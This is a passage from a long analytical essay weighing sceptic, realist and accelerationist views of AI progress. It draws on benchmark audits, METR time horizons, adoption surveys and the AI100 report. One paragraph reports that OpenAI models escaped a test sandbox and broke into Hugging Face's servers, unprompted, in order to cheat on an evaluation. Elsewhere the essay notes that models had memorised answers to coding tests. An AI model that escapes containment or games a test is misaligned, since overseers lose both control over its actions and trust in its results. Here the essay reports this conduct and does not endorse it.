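The calculation proves less than that. The amount of raw data is a poor measure of information, because one moment's view of a room is almost the same as the next. People born blind also develop normal intelligence with far less of this data. Frontier developers now train models on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning can lead a model to solutions that nobody has written down.

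LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. In November 2026 Elon Musk described an AI-assisted mathematical proof as the arrival of superintelligence. LeCun replied that nobody had yet built a level-5 car, one that drives itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of driving data (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Driverless taxis do carry customers, as one of his critics pointed out, but their makers needed far more data than a teenager does, and larger language models have not closed that gap.

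In Seoul in October, LeCun conceded that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so the research feedback loop could run for years on those abilities. He may be right that human-level intelligence needs a different kind of system, but that would not mean language models are about to stop improving.

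### Marcus and the hidden rules

Marcus believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, is achievable. But he doesn't expect language models to achieve it, as he explains in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025). For more than twenty years he has argued that neural networks need to be supplemented with symbolic AI, the tradition of writing explicit rules by hand that produced expert systems.

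He now says that the companies have taken this advice. In an interview discussed in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he claims that since late 2023 they have been surrounding their models with ordinary programming and hiding it. He attributes the secrecy to the pride of people who had bet everything on neural networks and to the ease of raising money with a simple story. Outsiders saw one such program in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. It ran to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. Developers call this outer program a harness.

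But the number of lines of code doesn't show where the ability comes from. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, notes that the model supplies the expertise, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject. This is nearly the reverse of an expert system, in which the rules held the expertise. Marcus can fairly claim to have predicted that networks alone would not be enough. But his argument gives no reason to expect a stall, because a hybrid that keeps improving is still progress.

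### Errors over a hundred steps

Marcus's complaint about reliability has more force, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the whole. Over 100 steps its chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake is less than 1%. LeCun applied the same reasoning in 2023 to the words of a single answer. If real agents' errors compound this way, raising scores on short tasks will do little for long ones until the error rate per step becomes tiny.

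METR's time horizons allow a rough test of whether a model's failures come at a constant rate. If they did, the length of task it completes 80% of the time would be about 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) of the length it completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 9%.

That result both helps and hurts the sceptics. It helps them because an employer who needs a task to succeed four times in five can rely on this model only for tasks of up to 27 minutes, not the hour and a half that a constant failure rate would imply. It also pushes back some forecasts. One extrapolation predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in January 2028, assuming that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the ratio is 9% instead, the date moves to about July 2028.

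But the same figures are inconsistent with errors accumulating at a constant rate. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on 27-minute tasks. If it kept failing at the same rate per minute, it would complete only about 9% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, but it completes half. One possible reason is that agents notice and repair their mistakes. Another is that some short tasks contain an obstacle the model cannot pass, while some long ones contain nothing it finds difficult. The ratio between the two task lengths is consistent with both explanations.

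Agents that repair their own errors would be much more likely to finish long tasks. If an agent catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it catches only half, the chance is 61%. Infobae's columnist recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would get lost. It would declare a task finished without checking anything, or lose information from the middle of a long job. Developers corrected such faults with rules outside the model. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

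On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step. The next day, two organisations from the Lean community certified the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

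If each of those lines had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error and nobody had checked them, the chance of a flawless proof would have been e^(−17), or about one in 24 million. A statistical model doesn't need to be that reliable when an exact checker can reject its mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the "fuzzy and statistical" AI model with the hyper-literal checker, and Marcus could reasonably claim that combining them is the hybrid approach he has been recommending.

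Most work has no equivalent of Lean, a program that can check whether a mathematical proof follows from its axioms. No program can confirm, for example, that a legal brief will persuade a judge. The reliability argument is therefore weakest in mathematics and parts of programming, where answers are easy to verify, but it still holds for much office work.

### Two broken coding tests

Sceptics also doubt that rising test scores show what companies claim. Developers may train models towards the tests, or the training data may have included the answers. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which audited two of the main AI coding tests in 2026.

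SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a plateau. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

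That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the test. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only three points above the record. The apparent plateau therefore came largely from the bad problems.

Other evidence in the audit pointed the opposite way. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning cited a detail from the software's later release notes that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to check whether models from three companies had memorized parts of the test. All three models had seen at least some of the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human fix for one problem word for word when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

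OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test also and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Broken tasks can explain only part of the 57-point rise. If 30 of every 100 tasks are broken and the best model at the end of the period passed all 30, it must still have passed at least about 50 of the 70 sound ones, or 72%. The best model at the start can have passed at most about 23 of those 70, or 33%. The score on sound tasks therefore at least doubled, even under the assumptions least favourable to the models. Memorised answers could also account for part of the rise, although OpenAI found much less contamination than in the older test and no model that could recite a complete fix.

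The second audit also bears on whether agents can check work. OpenAI used AI agents to investigate suspect tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and separately hired five engineers to review each task. The agent-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any suspect task. Agents can evidently find real faults in other people's tests, though they missed some that people caught.

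The audits are good reason to distrust any single score, and especially a small gap between two models' scores. They are much weaker evidence that the progress is an illusion. The strongest remaining doubt is whether success on well-defined tests carries over to ordinary work, where even the leading models failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Mitchell's fallacies and the record of overconfidence

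Mitchell argues that the field has always underestimated its task. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In 2019 Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell traces such forecasts to four mistaken assumptions, including the first-step fallacy.

People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can more easily match an adult at draughts than a one-year-old at perception and movement. Seeing and moving evolved over a vast period, so people do both without noticing the difficulty. Mitchell cites the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. LeCun's remark about teenage drivers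 is another example of Moravec's point. But if human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, LeCun cannot infer from a failure at driving that mathematics or AI research is out of reach.

Another mistake is to treat the name of a program or test as evidence of what a system can do. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that programmers would call a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When a model beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, news outlets reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading, though the model might have relied on shortcuts. The term "reasoning models" can cause the same confusion, so readers should check what a system did before accepting the name for it.

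Lastly, Mitchell doubts that intelligence resides in the brain alone. Hinton once reasoned that networks would need roughly as many connections as a brain has and that hardware engineers would supply them. Researchers who study embodied cognition think people build even abstract concepts on bodily experience. If they are right, adding computing power to a system without a body may never produce human-like understanding. This remains an open question, but the Riemann proof shows that such a system can contribute at the highest level to a subject as abstract as mathematics.

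Experts have been wrong so often that their certainty should count for little. But this history is a poor guide to what happens next, now that forecasters have measured trends to go by. Mitchell's list also includes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. That looked fanciful in 2021 but now looks somewhat early.

### Who profits from the forecasts

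The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote a well-known critique of language models, told the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport for *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that she expects AI's effects to depend on how many managers "fall for the hype from the people selling this tech". Her point applies to Altman and Amodei, whose companies need enormous investment and can attract it by promising dramatic change.

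The sceptics have interests too. LeCun reportedly raised $1 billion for AMI, and his investors will do best if language models turn out to be a dead end. Marcus has founded an AI company and published a book about what is wrong with the industry.

A motive is a reason to doubt claims that must be taken on trust, but it matters much less once others can check them. Alpöge announced his proof in the week of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect" that he had discussed with the company's leaders, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Commercial interest may well explain the date, but it has no bearing on the proof, which outsiders verified within a day. Bender's warning deserves more weight when applied to Anthropic's research speed-up, because the evidence for it is redacted.

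### The disappointment of August 2025

The sceptics' case looked strongest after OpenAI's release of GPT-5, which Marcus called "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the new model was better at programming and worse at some other things. Newport recalls in a blog post about his article that within days more than 4,000 people had signed a petition for the return of the previous model.

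The New Yorker published Newport's article on 12 August. He began with the scaling laws, which relate computing power to prediction error and which OpenAI researchers had described in 2020. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm them, but a larger model code-named Orion disappointed OpenAI in 2024, and developers turned to post-training, the later stages that refine a model. Newport compared this to tuning a car, which is useful but can't turn a Camry into a Ferrari. Less than two weeks later he told NSPR (2025) that making models bigger and training them longer "has stopped working across the board".

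He was largely right about how methods had changed. His conclusion also depended on the premise that post-training could bring only narrow, modest gains, and he had about a year of evidence for that. He cited Apple researchers who had found that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity, and a group at Arizona State University who called such reasoning "a brittle mirage" on unfamiliar problems.

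*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed at the time that GPT-5 was not a big step up from GPT-4 but denied that progress had therefore stalled. OpenAI had released a family of models with a router that chose between them, so GPT-5 was more a new product than a test of how far the methods could go.

Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in the industry in November 2025, Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told The Guardian that hitting a wall was clearly possible but unlikely. Later measurements went against the sceptical reading, as METR's 50% time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor and newer models surpassed GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Even the claim about larger training runs now looks too sweeping. Mowshowitz reports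 in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 showing that its models' pre-training had improved over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The improvement could be due to better data or algorithms rather than size.

Newport's milder forecasts have been more accurate. He expected programming and academia to change dramatically while most jobs changed little for some years, a view many realists would still accept.

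### The sceptics' own forecasts

Sceptics have made forecasts too, and some have failed. In early 2022 LeCun said that a model trained on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Little more than a year later, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and GPT-4 came out a year later. He could reply that he meant neural networks without symbolic methods, but most readers took the essay as a forecast about what AI would be able to do.

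The Riemann proof is the recent result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that models can only rearrange what they have seen, because no training data can have contained it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing", but adds that an exceptional mathematician guided Claude for months and that AI could not have done it alone. He is probably right about this proof, although Alpöge has said that Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances beyond his command of the mathematics. But heavy guidance is not always necessary. Torres relays a comparison with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus also called the proof inelegant because of its length. Within a week or so, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

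Marcus keeps score of his predictions, which few forecasters on any side do. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He graded them himself, and forecasts that something extraordinary will not happen within a year usually come true. But some were substantive, such as his prediction that agents would remain unreliable, which METR's 80% horizons for late 2025 support.

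In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on 13 November during the sell-off, he looked back over a longer period. In 2023 he had warned that no company would keep a technical lead, that price wars would follow, that profits would be scarce and that language models were unreliable. He claims he was right about all of this and names only one error, which is that high valuations lasted far longer than he expected.

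His claim about technical leads holds up well. OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, and in November 2026 its newest model only matched Anthropic's. His evidence on reliability is weaker. He cites studies in which companies saw little return, but slow adoption could also explain those results, and he admits "there is an argument that things are improving". The forecasts he reviews are also mostly commercial, so someone who read only his account would not learn that models had gone from failing at ten consecutive steps to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis.

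It omits one commercial forecast. In August 2025 Marcus told Newport that generative AI was a market of $50 billion, "maybe a hundred". The technology analyst Ed Zitron put it at $50 billion. By November 2026, on Marcus's own figures, Anthropic alone could still hope for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Valuation is not revenue, and investors may be wrong, but they were pricing in a far larger market than either man had described.

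### Better models and poor profits

Marcus has steadily shifted his case from the capabilities of models towards the profits of the companies that develop them. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) declared that the bubble had popped, arguing that model developers have no lasting technical advantage and so struggle to make money. This argument could hold even if the models are good. Whether the companies can become profitable remains open.

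The two kinds of scepticism, about technical progress and about profits, can conflict. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing one family of models. A company has to earn that back before a rival releases something better, so it has less time when the whole field improves faster. A stall would give it more time, but would also let competitors catch up and cut prices. Heavy losses at an AI company are therefore weak evidence that its models have stopped improving, and even an excellent new model does little to show that the company will ever make money.

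Someone can doubt language models and still think AGI could arrive fairly soon. Marcus told Newport that new techniques might make it attainable as early as the 2030s, sooner than many people who don't call themselves sceptics expect.

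## The realist case that progress continues but its effects come slowly

Realists expect poor returns in the early years even of a technology that works, because a firm takes much longer to change how it operates than a developer takes to train a better model. A company can buy an excellent model and go on working much as it did before. Hype-sceptics tend to treat poor returns on AI as evidence that the technology doesn't work well.

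Realism is mainly a claim about adoption, though it can look like a compromise between accelerationist and sceptic forecasts of progress. Someone who accepts every doubling on METR's chart can still expect most hospitals to work in 2035 much as they do now. If a new capability takes one year to invent, three to turn into a useful product and sixteen to spread through the economy, the whole process takes twenty years. If AI made invention ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 19.1 years. Halving the time it takes to spread would cut the total to twelve.

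That sum doesn't show that change will be gradual, because a fixed delay would postpone change without slowing it. If every improvement reached the economy exactly nineteen years after its invention, a doubling every year in the laboratory would become a doubling every year outside it, nineteen years later. Change will be gradual only if organisations can absorb a limited amount each year, however much is on offer. Realists therefore have to show that such a limit exists and that better AI won't simply remove it.

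### From invention to adoption

The best-known version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people stay in control of and that spreads as earlier tools did, as opposed to a superintelligent being with plans of its own. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they class even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

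They first separate three things that people often call "AI progress". A large language model is an invention, a method with certain capabilities. A code editor with a model built into it is an application of that invention. Adoption starts when individuals use such a tool to make simple apps (an example from Narayanan's slides on the essay) and continues until people and organisations have adapted what they do. The three happen on different timescales, and news about one is weak evidence about the others.

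Test scores belong to the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks and exams have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A model that passes the bar exam has shown that it can answer exam questions, but a lawyer's work consists of other tasks. Developers still have to build a product around the model and find out whether it helps anyone, which they can't learn from the score.

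Safety concerns slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Epic's program was far simpler than a frontier model, but some of a frontier model's faults also appear only in use, so a hospital that buys one has good reason to start small and watch it for a while. Many of the systems that make serious decisions about people still rely on statistical methods that are decades old, partly because people can inspect them.

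Organisations, by contrast, are slow because they often have to reorganise work before they benefit much from a new technology. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the central steam engine with one large motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, and gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings and new ways of managing people. Although the motors worked from the start, the change took roughly forty years.

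Regulation adds to both delays. Developers of many kinds of diagnostic software have to collect evidence and get a regulator's clearance before hospitals can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in safety-critical and other consequential fields, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do. Regulation is the easiest of their three causes of delay to reduce, because a government that wants faster adoption can change its rules in a year, though it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

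None of this holds back a student or a freelance programmer, so the argument implies that effects will be uneven as well as slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5, and they warned the new converts that they might have misunderstood it. The warning was fair, because a poor model is a setback for invention, and their argument is about what happens after invention, not whether a given model is good.

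Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about capabilities. They think "superintelligence" is incoherent as people usually conceive of it. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. Even if those predictions are wrong, hospitals could still take decades to adopt AI. A realist in the sense used here needs to accept only the claim about slow adoption.

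### The Stanford panel's verdict

On 10 November 2026 a panel of academics and industry researchers reached a conclusion close to the realist one in its 127-page report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. The panel was part of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began at Stanford in 2014 and asks a new panel every five years to answer the same standing questions. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor, chaired this year's panel of 12, whose members included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

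The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is reaching its limits, because new high-quality data is scarce and computing power for frontier models costs too much. According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the panel says it cost about $5 million to develop a leading model in 2021 and close to $500 million to train one in 2026. That is a hundredfold increase, or about 2.5 times a year. Another five years at that rate would bring the cost to $50 billion a model.

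The panel concludes that constraints on scaling are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute", according to the takeaways Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. It expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to contribute more. It also writes that if the current pace lasts, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The panel therefore expects a change of method, although the headline on Constantin's article, that scaling "is running out of road", makes the finding sound more like a forecast of a stall. Whether the new methods will be enough is a separate dispute.

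The panel concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way." It finds no sign of AI's impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, but it does find an enormous effect from spending on AI. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of American stock-market gains in 2025, and Infobae adds that some estimates attribute half of that year's growth in US GDP to AI infrastructure. These findings are compatible because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later gets useful work out of it.

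Infobae's reviewer points out that another chapter of the report presents American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of AI's impact, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the impact doesn't show in the data. The likeliest explanation is that one good year is ambiguous. Productivity, or output per hour of work, changes for many reasons, including which industries happen to be growing, so members of a panel could disagree about the same year.

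The panel is also not uniformly realist. It thinks AI is already transforming software development, mathematics and the creative industries, and idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) quotes it as saying that AI has cut some research from years to months or weeks. That fits the view that AI's effects are uneven, but in those fields they aren't slow. The panel's judgement also has limited value as a forecast. It admits that the previous panel, in 2021, didn't foresee ChatGPT, and it has warned that its own report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

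### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary enough to support very different accounts of its spread. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of data from the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts adoption by organisations at 88%. The US Census Bureau's survey of American firms puts it at 22%. The Census figure gives small and large firms equal weight, and most firms are small, which probably explains much of the gap. Surveys of larger organisations can also count a single team's experiment as adoption.

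The Census figure is more useful for measuring speed because the Bureau put the same question to firms over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), is among those who have drawn on it. The share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points, half of American firms will use AI about four years and eight months after the later reading. If it follows an S-curve instead, the quantity that grows steadily is the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of firms. The odds went from 0.22 to 0.28, and at that rate they reach 1, meaning half of all firms, after

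8 × ln(1/0.282) / ln(0.282/0.220) ≈ 40 months.

Either way, half of firms would be using AI by around 2030 or 2031. AI would be spreading much faster than electricity spread through factories, but much more slowly than the models are changing. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple in the eight months it took the share of firms using AI to rise by about a fifth. A firm also counts as a user in such figures whether it uses AI to write one newsletter or to run its warehouse.

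The consultancy McKinsey asked about a deeper kind of use in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A realist would expect this early on, since new systems cost money before they save any. But the share doesn't measure how much companies gained, so a company whose benefit grew from tiny to large would count the same in both years. Managers who approved the spending may also overstate its success, which makes the flat share a little stronger as evidence than a rising one would have been.

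AI has spread furthest in software, so if adoption were the only obstacle, the benefits should be plain there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied developers' output and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

Amdahl's law can reproduce the gap between the first two figures. If writing code makes up a share f of the work of getting a program out, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by a factor of

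1 / ((1 − f) + f/2.8),

which equals 1.3 when f is about 0.36. So the result is what one would see if roughly a third of the job were coding and the other two thirds, such as deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about, had not sped up at all. This treats activity as if it were speed and uses the top of the range, so 0.36 is only an illustration. The missing downloads need another explanation. People have only so much use for new apps, and making more of them doesn't create more hours in which to use them.

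Stanford HAI finds the same pattern more widely, with measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence for whole economies.

### Young workers first

The labour market is harder for realists to explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which the AI100 panel cites, followed workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs where AI already does part of the work, such as programming and customer service. Infobae reports that by June 2026 their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among people the same age in jobs less exposed to AI. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers in this age group has fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

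A fall of a fifth in about two years is fast, but it happened in one small part of the workforce, and mostly through companies not hiring. A 2026 study by Anthropic found no increase in unemployment in the exposed jobs, although firms were hiring young people more slowly. In Denmark, researchers found no effect on earnings or hours. The 19% figure also compares groups, so a boom in jobs that AI hardly affects would increase it even if nobody stopped hiring programmers.

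Companies may be adjusting in the easiest way, by hiring fewer juniors. That requires no reorganisation, whereas replacing a department means changing who does what and who answers for mistakes. If so, the effects could reach new workers years before they reach everyone else. In surveys that Stanford HAI collected, a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, while almost half expected little or no change. Large job losses had not yet appeared in overall employment figures.

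### AI that stays inside the laboratory

Accelerationists can accept nearly everything above and still deny that it matters for the pace of progress. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to persuade customers or wait for regulators, so its engineers can go from testing a tool to relying on it within a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI tools as routine in AI development, used to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, much faster adoption than any survey of ordinary firms has found.

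Realists should concede that slow diffusion in the economy doesn't block the research feedback loop, at least while investors keep paying for it. They reply that the loop speeds up invention, and that faster invention shortens the whole process only from 20 years to 19.1 in the earlier example. Hospitals could take just as long to start using AI models even if companies improved them twice as fast.

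That reply assumes the stages are independent, but they probably aren't. Much of the work of adoption is the sort AI does, such as connecting the model to the firm's records, rewriting procedures and testing the result. A model good enough to do this work lowers the cost of its own adoption, whereas electric motors never helped to redesign a factory. If AI cut the adoption stage from sixteen years to eight, the total would drop to about eleven years even before the next generation arrived.

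The reason a firm is slow to adopt AI therefore matters. Some employers, such as Epoch AI, are waiting for a model good enough to do their work, and better models could end that wait quickly. Others already have a good enough model but no legal way to use it, or no manager willing to rearrange a department, and they will still be waiting after the next release. The surveys count both as slow adopters. Asking non-users what would have to change before they adopted AI would cost little and do more to settle this dispute than another figure for how many use it.

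Some effects of AI don't depend on diffusion. The AI100 report recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. They did this without being told to, in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. In April, Anthropic had held back the public release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Both cases required only one laboratory. Slow economic change is therefore no reason to expect cyberattacks, or anything else a single user can do, to come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misuse and accidents, and they recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to withstand and recover from harm. But their argument about speed concerns averages across many organisations.

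### The speed of ChatGPT

Accelerationists also deny that adoption is slow. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% adoption, faster than the personal computer or the internet did, which seems to be evidence against slow diffusion.

The comparison flatters AI somewhat. A household had to buy a computer, and a telephone company had to provide the line. Anyone who already has both can open a chatbot for nothing. The figure also counts people who have tried it and people who depend on it alike. A better guide to the economic effect is roughly

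gain in productivity ≈ share of working hours that use AI × gain within those hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, output across the economy would rise by about 0.1% to 0.9%. Both the share of hours and the productivity gain have surely risen since then, but the calculation shows how most people can use a technology without raising output much. A 5% rise would require using AI for a fifth of all working hours at the same benefit, or a tenth at twice the benefit.

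It also shows how the effects could speed up. Because the terms multiply, tripling the hours and doubling the benefit would raise the gain sixfold without any new users. People who check only how many firms have adopted AI could miss that increase.

### An excuse for a product that doesn't work

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that this argument can excuse a product that doesn't work. Its seller can always say that customers haven't learned to use it yet, and four years in, it is convenient to point out that electricity took forty. The same defence could have been made in 1985 for expert systems, which did not go on to transform the economy.

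Measured gains in narrow tasks make it hard to claim that AI doesn't work. Sceptics have a better argument, that these gains disappear before they reach anything a customer would pay for, and there is good evidence for it. Large companies scaled up their use of agents, but the share of companies that saw a difference in profit did not rise. Developers produced far more code, but software downloads did not rise to match. Realists say the reorganisation around AI is still to come, while sceptics say there is nothing to reorganise around, and the evidence so far is consistent with both views.

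Tracking the same firms over several years would help show whether realists or sceptics are right. Factories that rebuilt around electric motors pulled ahead of those that hadn't. If realists are right, companies that changed their work around AI in 2024 and 2025 should by now be doing better than similar companies that only bought licences, and the gap should widen every year. Sceptics would expect little gap, with many early users quietly giving up. McKinsey's flat 37% slightly favours the sceptics, but many of the firms now scaling agents began within the past year and have hardly had time to reorganise. If the figure is still flat in 2028, it will be much stronger evidence against the realists.

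### What would show that realists are wrong

Critics have told Narayanan and Kapoor that their view is almost a tautology. In the 2025 guide they partly accept this, but say the view is worth stating because it contrasts with the superintelligence worldview, which may seem just as obvious to those who hold it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, but that has no bearing on whether the essay is right. The charge of tautology is more serious, because if a weak model, a strong model, flat profits and rapidly rising user numbers are all compatible with realism, none of them is evidence for it.

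The realist position can be tested if its supporters give dates. The claim that diffusion in consequential fields takes decades would be very hard to defend if most American hospitals or courts handed important decisions to a new kind of AI system within three years of its release. The claim that AI's economic effects come slowly would be equally hard to defend if US output per hour grew by 4% a year, about twice its usual pace, for three or four years in a row with no recession to rebound from. One strong year, as 2025 may have been, isn't enough.

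A shrinking gap between a model's release and its serious use in business could refute the realist case sooner. If institutions limit adoption, that gap should stay about the same from one generation of models to the next. If it keeps shrinking as models improve, the models were the obstacle, and accelerationists were right to expect economic effects to follow improvements in the models. The Census Bureau's question can't be used to measure this because it counts users of any AI, old or new. Measuring it would require asking firms which model they rely on and for what.

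Realism could also prove wrong in the sceptics' favour. New models might stop outranking old ones, which would refute the realist claim that progress continues. Or progress might continue, but firms that have used AI heavily for five years and rebuilt their work around it might still earn no more than their competitors. The comparison with electricity would then no longer support realism, because factories that rebuilt around electricity did gain.

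## How people who build and use AI came to their views

Where people work partly predicts which of these positions they hold. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI doing AI research. Most of those at frontier companies thought there was a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement. Academics more often expected large obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

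Staff at AI companies may know something that outsiders don't. They may also have joined because they already believed in the technology, or have come to believe in it because their pay depends on it. Interviews with practitioners give some evidence about each of these explanations, though people don't always report accurately why they believe things.

### Laboratory researchers and academics

Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field grouped the answers into themes, and the team used Claude to sort the transcripts into the categories it compared across employers.

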